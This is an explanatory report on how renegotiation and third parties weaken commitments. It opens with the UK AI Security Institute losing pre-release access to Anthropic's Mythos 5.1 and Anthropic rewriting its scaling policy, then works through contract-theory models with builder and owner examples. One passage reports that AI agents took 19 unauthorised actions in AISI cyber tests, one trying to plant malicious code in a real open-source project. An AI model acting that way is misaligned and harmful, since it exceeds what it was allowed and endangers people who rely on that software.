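The UK's AISI lost access to an important model in September 2026, although as far as is known nobody broke a contract. It had previously had considerable access. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic had said a year earlier that it gave government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. Their findings had led Anthropic to change its defences.

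The US government first interrupted foreign access on 12 June, when the Department of Commerce barred non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the ban on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which called the administration's approach volatile. US authorities had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of a Financial Times story. AISI had tested the models before the ban. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release.

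Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a small group of approved American organisations. AISI did not get access before the launch. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The public learned of it about a week after the launch, when the Financial Times reported concern inside the British government. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reported that comparable US organisations had received access.

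Anthropic's public explanation was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", which describes the decision but gives no reason for it. Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected US organisations. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for the change, but had no confirmation at the time.

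On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The stated reason, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, was to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. This would be consistent with the policy if the US had already finished testing Astra, but the official did not say that it had.

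Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, cites a British official who confirmed the White House's request. It also says that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation over Mythos. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is the most likely explanation, but the September reports do not say when the White House made the request, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the connection.

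Anthropic may also have been cautious because of incidents in AISI's cyber tests. In August AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during the tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately switched off the developer's cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, and Anthropic paused some external cyber tests afterwards. But these incidents don't explain why American organisations could have the new model and AISI could not.

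The US reversed its position in October. CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had kept its access. Narayan had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring it about. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

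Of the five ways, this is closest to non-renewal. AISI tested models by invitation, and Anthropic did not invite it to test this one. The June ban was a legal order, which no agreement between Anthropic and AISI could have overridden. The later intervention was only a request, but a company that depends on the US government's goodwill may treat a request much like an order. In both cases, a third party could cut off AISI's access without AISI's consent.

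AISI could still examine Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but it blocks much of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows. Testing Mythos 5.1 later could still reveal problems, but Anthropic could no longer fix them before launch.

### Anthropic rewrites its pause promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's frontier safety policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

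Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and says that the company cannot commit to the second list by itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new policies for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. These were among the main changes:

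| Subject | Earlier promise | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with unacceptable risks | Do not train or deploy them | No general promise to pause; delays only in certain competitive situations |
| Security against theft of the weights by a state | Required once models reached a higher level of ability | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that could do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job | Make a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such case required; the threshold is now AI that compresses two years of progress into one |
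| Reports on overall risk | None in this form | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in place. It also promised to publish goals for improving them and to grade its own progress, but said the goals were "not hard commitments".

An appendix still contains a narrower promise to delay. If Anthropic has a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic judges both its lead and the strength of the argument. It acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether such a situation has arisen, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that Anthropic had broken this promise.

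Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one developer paused, the least careful ones might set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

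The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in the second version also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who believed it was.

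They disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds, because they thought, reasonably, that admitting to constraints was more honest than keeping a promise nobody would follow. They also acknowledged that the old promise had an advantage, since a developer that broke it by releasing a dangerous model would have faced far more public criticism than one that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then releases the model anyway.

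People outside Anthropic could complain about the change but not stop it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose revisions. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic promises to publish each new version, with a list of the changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

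Outsiders can see when Anthropic revises its policy, but they can't count on learning of a breach. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If Anthropic confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board but is not required to tell the public. A company that expects to break its policy can also avoid a reportable violation by changing the policy first.

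Anthropic has repeatedly revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, Anthropic lists version 3.3 as effective from 26 May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. The company has promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Even if some revisions are minor, the reviewer for 2026 will first have to establish which version applied on which day.

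## Why the chance to renegotiate weakens a contract

Neither party to a renegotiation expects to lose by it at the moment they agree. It can still do damage, because someone who foresees the new terms may behave differently from the start. Fudenberg and Tirole study this in a model with four steps:

1. A principal offers a contract and an agent accepts it.
2. The agent chooses how much effort to make, which the principal cannot see.
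3. The principal may offer a new contract. The agent accepts it or keeps the old one.
4. The result arrives, and the principal pays under whichever contract is in force.

The third step matters most when results take a long time to appear. An executive's investment may take five years to prove good or bad, and until then only the executive knows how carefully she chose it. A builder may finish a cellar in September, but the owner will not learn whether it stays dry until the winter is over.

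The principal in the model cares only about the average payoff. The agent is risk-averse, meaning he prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average.

### A wage for a dry cellar

The numbers below come from an example in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026), with a builder and an owner added. The builder's utility is the square root of his wage, minus 2 if he works carefully. He can get a utility of 10 elsewhere. The cellar stays dry with probability 0.75 if he is careful and 0.25 if he is careless. A dry cellar is worth 1,300 to the owner and a wet one 100, so careful work brings her 1,000 on average and careless work 400.

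If a court could confirm that the builder had been careful, the owner would promise him 144 for careful work, because √144 − 2 = 10. Economists call this outcome the first best. Since she cannot see his effort, she has to pay by result. Let *g* be the utility of his wage if the cellar is dry and *b* the utility if it is wet. Careful work must be at least as attractive as careless work:

0.75*g* + 0.25*b* − 2 ≥ 0.25*g* + 0.75*b*, so *g* − *b* ≥ 4.

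The job must also be worth taking:

0.75*g* + 0.25*b* − 2 ≥ 10.

The cheapest solution is *g* = 13 and *b* = 9, so the owner pays 169 for a dry cellar and 81 for a wet one. A careful builder earns 147 on average, including an extra 3 to compensate him for the risk. This is the second best, the most the owner can achieve when effort is hidden and the contract is binding. The builder gets 10 whether or not he is careful, but a slightly wider gap between the two wages would make him strictly prefer careful work.

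Suppose he has finished the cellar carefully and winter has not begun. The contract is now worth 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 9 = 12 to him, the same as a sure wage of 144. If the owner offers him 144, or a penny more, he has no reason to refuse, and she saves 3 on average.

A builder who expects this offer will be careless, because he'll collect 144 anyway and end up with a utility of 12 instead of 10. The owner then pays 144 for work that brings her 400, a gain of 256. She would have gained more, 300, by paying him a flat 100 and expecting no care.

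She might try to prevent this with a clause that forbids any later change. American courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses, as Attar and colleagues point out. In a 1919 New York case, Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Even a willing court would seldom get the chance to enforce one, because both parties want the change, so neither would sue.

### Why careful work cannot be certain

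Fudenberg and Tirole proved that no contract in their model can make the agent work hard with certainty. If the owner were certain that the builder had been careful, she would replace his contract with a sure wage, and a builder who expected that would have no reason to be careful. She keeps the original contract only if she has some doubt, because a careless builder would also accept the sure wage of 144, although he would have cost her only 103 on average under the original contract.

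One solution is to offer the builder a menu once the work is done: a safe wage of 100 or the risky contract that pays 169 or 81. A careful builder takes the risky contract because it is now worth 12 to him and the safe wage is worth only 10. A careless builder values both at 10 and takes the safe wage. This saves the owner 3, and she gains nothing by exposing him to risk.

When they renegotiate, the owner cannot tell whether the builder was careful, just as an insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose she reduces the risk in the second contract a little, so that it pays 167.70 or 83.72. A careful builder is no worse off, because the lower risk makes up for a fall of 0.29 in his average wage. But a careless builder would now prefer this contract to the safe wage of 100, so she has to raise the safe wage to 102.01 to keep him on it. The change costs her 2.01 if he was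 careless and saves her 0.29 if he was careful, so she gains on average only if he is nearly seven times as likely to have been careful as careless.

For very small changes, Fudenberg and Tirole give an exact limit. Let *x* be the probability of careful work and Φ(*u*) the wage that provides utility *u*, which here is *u*². Let *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ be the chances of a dry cellar with careful and careless work. At the highest *x* that leaves the owner no profitable new offer,

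*x* / (1 − *x*) = Φ′(10)(*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ) / {[Φ′(13) − Φ′(9)] *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)}.

The numerator reflects the cost of paying a careless builder more, and the denominator reflects the saving from giving a careful builder less risk. In the example, the right-hand side is 10/1.5, so *x* is 20/23, or about 87%.

The builder is therefore careful 87% of the time and careless 13% of the time. He is willing to choose at random because he gets 10 either way. Fudenberg and Tirole offer a more natural reading, in which builders differ slightly in how much they dislike careful work and the owner cannot see the difference. Those who mind it least always work carefully and the rest never do, so the percentages describe the owner's uncertainty about which kind she has hired. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that this reading works for two levels of effort and expected it to hold more widely.

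With a binding contract, the owner would gain 1,000 − 147 = 853 on average. With the menu, she gains about 781. Her ability to save 3 after the work is done lowers her average gain by 72 from the outset, and she never makes that saving because the menu leaves her no new offer worth making.

Renegotiation can also happen openly, with the same result. The owner signs only the risky contract at first. Once the work is finished, she offers every builder a guaranteed 100 instead, which careless builders accept and careful ones decline.

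The owner can sometimes raise the chance of careful work by paying the builder more than he could get elsewhere, which economists call giving him a rent. If she adds one unit of utility to every wage in the example, the limit on that chance rises from 87% to 88%. She then pays a careful builder 25 more on average and a careless one 21 more, which is far too much for one percentage point. With this utility function, a rent would be worthwhile only if careful work added more than about 2,100 to her average benefit, instead of 600.

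Fudenberg and Tirole thought executive pay roughly fit their theory. Many executives could choose how risky their pay would be, for instance by turning an earned bonus into stock options. In 1980, 83 of the 100 largest US corporations had stock option plans, which let executives choose when to cash in, while only 14 had plans that restricted the sale of shares. Fudenberg and Tirole called this a casual impression, and taxes or many other things could also explain the pattern.

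Their result also depends on who makes the new offer. Wickelgren's *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (2003) reports that later work by Ching-To Ma and Steven Matthews found that the second best survives a single round of renegotiation if the agent makes the offer. For example, if the builder asks for a sure 144 in October, the owner may take the request as a sign that he was careless, and refuse. But she doesn't have to read it that way, and Attar and colleagues note that Ma's model has other possible outcomes.

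### When the owner can see the work

Fudenberg, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that renegotiation does no harm if the parties always know each other's preferences over contracts and the agent has free access to a perfect capital market. Hidden effort breaks the first condition, because a careful builder values the risky contract more than a careless one does, and the owner doesn't know whether the builder was careful.

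In 1991 Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz asked what happens if effort is observable but not verifiable. Suppose the owner visits the site every day, so she knows whether the builder was careful but cannot prove it in court. They sign the same contract as before, which pays him 169 or 81. Before winter she offers to replace it with a sure 144 if he was careful or a sure 100 if he was careless.

Each offer matches what the builder would get by refusing it. The original contract is worth 12 to a careful builder, so he would refuse anything below 144. It is worth only 10 to a careless builder, who accepts 100. After subtracting the cost of effort, the builder gets 10 in both cases, so a slightly wider gap between the original contract's payments is enough to make him careful. He never receives the original payments of 169 or 81, but they still provide the incentive because they determine what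 he would get by refusing the new offer.

| | Chance of careful work | Builder's pay | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contract, hidden effort | 100% | 169 or 81 | 853 |
| Renegotiation, hidden effort | 87% | 169 or 81 if careful; 100 if careless | 781 |
| Renegotiation, effort visible to the owner | 100% | 144 | 856 |

The owner now does better than under a binding contract, because renegotiation removes the risk once it has served its purpose. More observation strengthens this contract, whereas it weakened a threat in the earlier case of the leaking roof and the second house.

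These figures assume that the owner makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the owner and builder split the savings equally instead, a careful builder gets 145.5, halfway between 144 and 147, and a careless one gets 101.5, halfway between 100 and 103. After the cost of effort, careless work is then very slightly better for the builder. The owner can correct this by lowering the wage for a wet cellar from 81 to 76. They would then settle on about 144 after careful work and between 97 and 98 after careless work.

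Hermalin and Katz tried to extend their result to shared bargaining power in general, but their proof contained a mistake. Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, gave a correct proof under a slightly stronger assumption. The proof requires that whenever the principal would owe more under the old contract, the agent gets at least some fixed share of the increase in the new settlement. It also requires some set of results that the desired effort makes more likely than any other level of effort does.

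They identified two limits. First, if hard work leaves the agent too tired to bargain well, he may lose in the negotiation what he earned by working, and they give an example in which no contract can then secure the effort. Second, when results are weak evidence of effort, the gap between the two wages has to be very large, and the wage after a bad result may even be negative. A court might strike that down as a penalty, and with so much at stake, the parties may not reach a sensible settlement.

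### A coin that only the builder sees

Owners often cannot watch the work. Attar and colleagues found a way to restore the second best even then, by controlling who learns what and when. Their contract includes what they call a self-revealing mechanism. It can be a computer program that receives a private message from the builder and tosses a fair coin. The process runs as follows:

1. The builder accepts the contract and does careful or careless work.
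2. The owner may offer new terms.
3. Before he answers, the builder privately reports either "no offer" or "offer". The program tosses the coin and shows the result only to him.
4. He accepts the new terms or keeps the original contract.
5. If he keeps the original contract, the program discloses his report and the coin to everyone, and they determine his pay. If he accepts the new terms, both stay secret.

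With their numbers, the original contract pays:

| Report | Coin | Dry cellar | Wet cellar | Worth to a careful builder once the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | Either | 169 | 81 | 12 |
| Offer | Heads | 121 | 49 | 10 |
| Offer | Tails | 225 | 121 | 14 |

Suppose the builder was careful and the owner again offers him a sure 144, which is worth 12 to him. He reports the offer. If the coin lands heads, his original contract is now worth only 10, so he takes the 144. If it lands tails, the contract is worth 14, so he refuses and she pays him 199 on average. She therefore pays an average of (144 + 199) / 2 = 171.5, compared with 147 if she had made no offer.

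A lower offer doesn't help her. The cheapest one he would accept is slightly over 100, and he would accept it only on heads. It would cost her about 149.5 on average, compared with 147 under the original contract. To be sure he accepts, she would have to offer at least 196. A lower offer doesn't help if she suspects he was careless either, because the cheapest acceptable one would then cost her 105.5 on average, compared with 103 under the original contract. She therefore makes no offer, and since the builder gains nothing by counting on one, he may as well be careful.

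He is still indifferent between careful and careless work, so Attar and colleagues consider a version that pays slightly less for careless work, which makes him strictly prefer to be careful. They use it to prove that the second best is the only equilibrium outcome when the owner can choose among mechanisms of this type. In the example, she gets her 853 back.

The lottery has this effect only if the builder knows the coin's result and the owner does not. If he had to answer the offer before he saw the coin, the original contract would be worth 12 to him on average, and he would accept 144. If the owner could see his report, she could make a generous offer that applied only to builders who had reported "no offer". But a court cannot enforce the wages in the table without knowing the report and the coin. Attar and colleagues call this conflict the verifiability paradox, and the delayed disclosure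 resolves it.

### What the mechanism requires

The builder must have time to send his message before he answers the owner's offer. Even if the owner announces that her offer expires in one minute, she cannot take away his right to use the mechanism, because the original contract grants it and she cannot change that contract alone. *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, based this right on the legal doctrine of duress, which protects a party's chance to seek advice before signing new terms.

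The main result covers renegotiation with one new offer. Any fixed number of rounds leads to the same outcome, because all the real bargaining happens in the last round. If the rounds can continue indefinitely, with some chance that talks break down in each, a modified mechanism can still produce the second-best outcome, but the proof does not rule out others.

A more restrictive assumption is that a new contract must replace the old one completely. Suppose the owner instead offers a side deal on top of it. If the original contract pays 169, the builder returns 24, and if it pays 81, the owner adds 64. Otherwise the side deal changes nothing. A builder who reports "no offer" and accepts gets a sure 145, which is worth slightly more than 12 to him. The owner saves 2, and the mechanism fails. Attar and colleagues propose a version in which the wage for a wet cellar is the same whatever the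 builder reported, so that this payment doesn't reveal his report. They say it works for a common family of utility functions, but the paper does not include the proof.

The paper also shows how the parties could run the mechanism on a public blockchain, without a trusted go-between. The builder records his report in scrambled form and unscrambles it later, when anyone can check that he has not changed it. Since a blockchain cannot show a coin toss to only one person, this version makes the coin public and gives the builder a choice of two "offer" reports, one that pays well on heads and one that pays well on tails. The paper includes about 50 lines of sample code as a proof of concept. The code takes its coin toss from a clock, sets no money aside for the wages and relies on the owner to report the result truthfully. It also tosses the coin only after the owner's report, whereas in the theory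 the builder sees the coin before he answers the offer.

Another problem is that the builder can unscramble the report early. The owner could offer 145 to any builder who proves to her that he reported "no offer". He would gain slightly by agreeing and she would save 2, as with the side deal. So the report must be hidden from the owner, and the builder must also be unable to prove to her what he reported.

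## When leaving an outcome unobserved strengthens a contract

The mechanism that Attar and colleagues propose works because the owner bargains without knowing what the builder has reported. Economists had already found simpler cases in which a party does better by not knowing something.

### Why extra information should be harmless

Suppose an owner pays a builder according to whether the cellar stays dry, and then learns she can also measure the thickness of the walls for free. If both can bind themselves to a contract, the measurement can't hurt her, because she can still sign the old contract and ignore it. If the measurement carries information about the builder's effort, Holmström and Shavell's 1979 results imply that she should use it.

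The argument holds only if she can ignore what she has learned. She can leave the measurement out of the contract, but she will still know the result when she decides whether to offer new terms.

Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, explain that a contract that was best at the start may not stay best, because the parties may learn something or one of them may do something irreversible. In an example of the second, a teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. Once they have studied, everyone would be happier without the test, but pupils who expect her to cancel it won't study.

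They also argue that if the original contract can cover everything the parties observe, the chance to renegotiate can only hurt them, because they could have written any useful change into it from the start. Hermalin and Katz's owner gained from renegotiation because her contract could not cover the effort she observed.

### A threat that knowledge weakens

In *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer 1995), a principal finds it harder to commit to threats when information about an agent's performance is easier to get. The agent chooses how hard to work in each of two periods, and between them the principal may learn how able the agent is. If she doesn't, the agent has more reason to believe she will punish a bad result.

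The owner with two houses, from the beginning of this report, faces the same problem. She needs one roof this year and another next year. Half of all builders are able, and each builder knows whether he is. An able builder's roof stays dry with probability 0.8 if he takes care and 0.4 if he doesn't, while other builders' roofs always leak. Taking care costs a builder 2, and the second job is worth 10 to him. No builder takes care on the second roof, because there is no third job to win.

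Suppose first that the owner can see only whether the roof leaks, and that she replaces any builder whose roof does.

1. Taking care raises an able builder's chance of keeping the job by 0.4, which is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to him. This is more than the cost of 2, so he takes care.
2. The first roof stays dry with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
3. If it leaks, the chance that the builder is able is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or one in six. His second roof would stay dry with probability 0.4/6, or about 0.07. A new builder's would stay dry with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so she really does want to replace him.
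4. If the first roof stays dry, she knows the builder is able and keeps him. The second roof then stays dry with probability 0.40.
5. Overall, the second roof stays dry with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. She expects 0.40 + 0.28 = 0.68 dry roofs.

Now suppose she learns after the first job whether the builder is able. If an able builder's roof leaks, she still prefers him to a stranger, since his second roof has a 0.40 chance of staying dry and a stranger's has 0.20. He wants the job too, so they agree to drop the clause that would replace him. Able builders foresee this and stop taking care. The first roof now stays dry with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. For the second, she keeps able builders and replaces the others, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. She expects only 0.50 dry roofs in total.

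If she could see ability and also commit in advance, she would replace every builder who was not able and keep half of the able ones whose roofs leaked. An able builder would then gain 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 by taking care, which just covers the cost of doing so. The second roof would stay dry with probability 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.29, where the terms are for able builders who succeeded, able builders who failed, and everyone else.

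| | First roof dry | Second roof dry | Expected dry roofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner cannot see ability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Owner sees ability and can renegotiate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Owner sees ability and cannot renegotiate | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The last row agrees with the benchmark. An owner who can bind herself could get 0.68 by ignoring what she sees, and she gets slightly more by using it. If she can't bind herself, observing ability helps her choose the second builder, which is worth 0.02, but reduces what she gets from the first roof by 0.20.

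The same example shows why Crémer states the result in terms of the cost of information. Suppose that investigating a builder after a leak costs the owner the equivalent of 0.10 dry roofs. She never investigates, because the information is worth at most 0.075 to her. Then a new tool cuts the cost to 0.02. The information is worth 0.033 after a leak even if she believes that able builders took care, so she now investigates every time. Able builders respond by taking no care, and she is left with about 0.48 dry roofs after subtracting the cost of the investigations, nearly a third less than before the tool.

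Not seeing the builder's ability helps the owner only if the threat of losing the second job is enough to make him take care. If that job were worth 4 to him instead of 10, care would gain him 1.6 at a cost of 2, so he wouldn't bother, whatever the owner could see. She would then expect 0.50 dry roofs if she could see ability and 0.44 if she couldn't.

### A machine that reveals too much

In Crémer's model, ignorance keeps one party's threat credible. In *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) study a contract meant to insure the agent but that both parties later want to change.

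A risk-averse manager agrees to perform a task for an owner. After signing, he alone learns how easily he can delegate parts of it. He then invests in capital and, later, hires workers. The owner and manager would both like the contract to pay him more if delegating turns out to be hard. But the owner can judge this only from the capital and labour the manager uses, so a manager who finds delegating easy may pretend that it is hard.

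The builder can again stand in for the manager. After signing, he learns whether the ground is good or bad, which are equally likely. He can rent a digging machine and afterwards hire labourers. The numbers here are invented for illustration and show how much he saves after paying for them:

| | Bad ground | Good ground |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Labourers only | 2 | 10 |
| Machine and labourers | −10 | 20 |

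A machine without labourers loses money on good or bad ground. The builder dislikes risk so much that he judges a contract by its worst outcome. The owner has to break even, so any bonus she pays the builder on bad ground must come out of his pay on good ground.

If both parties can bind themselves, the contract gives the builder a bonus of 10 when he uses neither machine nor labourers, and takes 10 from him when he uses both. He ends up with 10 on either ground. On good ground he gains nothing by pretending the ground is bad, because he would give up savings of 20 to improve his pay by 20. On bad ground the contract wastes the 2 that labourers would have saved him, but if it let him hire them, he would give up less by pretending.

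Renegotiation undermines this because the builder decides about the machine before he hires labourers. A builder who does not rent one reveals that the ground is bad. The owner can then offer him a bonus of 8 to hire labourers after all. He is no worse off, and she saves 2. But a builder on good ground who expects this offer will skip the machine too. He will save 10 with labourers and collect the bonus of 8, ending up with 18 instead of 10.

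The parties can write a contract that gives the owner no reason to make such an offer, but each way of doing so has a drawback. They can allow labourers on bad ground from the start, but pretending then costs the builder only 10, and any bonus above 5 would make it worthwhile. Or they can rule out the machine on any ground, so that the owner learns nothing from its absence. A compromise is for a quarter of the builders on good ground to go without the machine. Four in five of the builders without one are then on bad ground. The new offer would save the owner 2 on each of those four but cost her 8 on the fifth, so she gains nothing on average by making it.

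| What the owner sees | Builder's result on bad ground | Builder's result on good ground |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and labourers, with no renegotiation | 10 | 10 |
| Both, and the contract allows labourers on bad ground | 7 | 15 |
| Both, and nobody uses a machine | 5 | 5 |
| Both, and a quarter of builders on good ground skip the machine | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Labourers only | 10 | 10 |

In the last row the owner cannot see the machine. The bonus depends only on whether the builder hires labourers, and he gets 10 on either kind of ground, as he would under a binding contract. The owner loses nothing by not watching the machine, because a builder without labourers has no use for one, whether he is honest or pretending. She learns what the ground is like only from whether he hires labourers, and by then it is too late to renegotiate.

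Leaving the labourers unobserved instead would not help, because the builder would hire them on bad ground anyway, as also happens with renegotiation. Dewatripont and Maskin prove more generally that observing only the first input is never better than observing both.

### The conditions for leaving it unobserved

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, θ₁ and θ₂ are the productivity of outside help in the bad and good states, *r* is the unit cost of capital and *w* is the wage. For any θ₁, there are positive numbers *a* and *b* such that if θ₂ > *a* and θ₂/*r* < *b*, observing only labour is strictly better than observing both labour and capital whenever *w* is low enough. Observing only labour then does as well as a binding contract that uses both.

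The two states must therefore differ greatly. Capital must be expensive enough that a manager in the bad state, or one who pretends to be in it, uses little of it even when no one is watching. Labour must be cheap enough that hiring more is worthwhile even in the bad state, since this tempts the parties to renegotiate. Capital and labour must also work well together, so that using the same amount of capital in both states would be costly. The manager must also dislike risk enough, which he does if, for example, his dislike of a given gamble stays the same as he gets richer.

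Watching both inputs can be better when a condition fails. If a machine alone saved 6 on good ground, a pretender would rent one in secret. The largest safe bonus would then fall from 10 to 7, and a builder who judges by the worst outcome would do better with an owner who watched both inputs, which would give him 8.75. A builder who minded risk less might also prefer an even chance of 7 or 15 to a certain 10. Dewatripont and Maskin show that watching both is best if labour costs at least as much as capital and there is enough uncertainty.

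An owner who cannot see the capital may still be able to renegotiate if she knows that the manager has already chosen it. A builder on good ground who has paid for a machine has more to lose by pretending the ground is bad, because the machine would stand idle. The owner could now let a builder on bad ground hire a few labourers for a smaller bonus without tempting the builder on good ground to pretend. Dewatripont and Maskin therefore assume that she can't tell when the manager has set capital. This could happen, for example, if he invests at a random time that only he knows and hires workers soon afterwards. At any given moment, he is then unlikely to have invested but not yet hired.

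She must also be unable to change her mind and look later. Dewatripont and Maskin think this is realistic where monitoring has to begin early. For instance, if nobody counts the hours that go into training a workforce, it may be impossible to reconstruct them a year later. Leaving out the monitor also has an advantage over a clause that forbids renegotiation, because no court has to enforce the monitor's absence.

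This is a reason for simple contracts even if complicated ones cost nothing to write. Dewatripont and Maskin also conjectured, but did not prove, that longer-term contracts should be simpler because renegotiation causes more trouble over time.

### Adding signals within one period

In those models, the harmful information arrives partway through the contract. Bijapur's *Moral hazard and renegotiation of multi-signal contracts* finds that extra signals can do harm even when they all arrive together in a single period. Each additional signal lowers the agency cost, which is the principal's loss from not seeing effort directly. But it can also weaken her commitment not to renegotiate, which gives the agent less reason to work. The parties may therefore do best to leave an informative signal out of the contract.

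This result shows what can happen in certain circumstances. It is not a general reason to prefer fewer signals, because the reduction in agency costs from observing an additional signal may outweigh the damage to commitment.

### Selling a firm to stop seeing its accounts

A government that owns a firm can read its accounts, and often finds it hard to refuse the firm money. Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, argues that selling the firm can make a refusal credible, because the new owner controls the accounts and the government no longer knows the firm's costs. His model assumes that no long-term contract can tie the manager's pay or the subsidy to costs.

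Suppose a ferry is worth 100 to the public with a full timetable and 60 with a half timetable. The full timetable costs 40 and the half timetable 20 if costs are low, or 70 and 35 if costs are high. A manager can raise the chance of low costs from 30% to 60% by working hard, at a personal cost of 3.

A government that owns the ferry will always run the full timetable, since this brings a net 60 instead of 40 when costs are low, and 30 instead of 25 when they are high. The manager gets a fixed wage and knows the service won't be cut, so doesn't work hard. The government gains 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39 on average.

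If a private owner runs the ferry himself, the government offers him a choice of 55 for the full timetable or 35 for half. With low costs he makes 15 either way, so he may as well run the full one. With high costs he breaks even on half and would lose money on the full one. The government would gain 5 by restoring the full timetable on a high-cost ferry, but it would have to offer 70, and a low-cost owner would claim the 70 too, so the cut is credible. Working hard raises the owner's expected profit by 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 and costs him 3, so he has a reason to do it.

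The government gains 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 25 = 37 from the service. It can also charge the owner 6 for the ferry beforehand, his expected profit after the cost of his effort, for a total of 43. If it could see costs and still get the manager to work hard, the total would be 45. The difference of 2 is the loss from cutting the timetable when costs are high.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Privatization* (Schmidt 1996), the firm's managers try harder to save money because the government would cut the subsidy if costs were high. An earlier version of the model had a hired manager who likes running a large firm, which Schmidt considers more realistic than an owner-manager. In both versions, the government accepts an inefficient level of production in exchange for lower costs.

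### Watching decisions instead of results

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks when a principal who sees the outcome of an agent's action should avoid seeing the action itself. The agents are experts who want to appear competent. They have no long-term contract to renegotiate, but the principal still has trouble committing to ignore useful information.

His numerical example fits a fund manager who must decide whether to sell a share or hold it. The price is equally likely to be about to fall or about to rise. Half of managers are good and half are bad, and they don't know which they are. A good manager always recognises a coming fall but can only guess when the price is about to rise, while a bad manager guesses in both cases.

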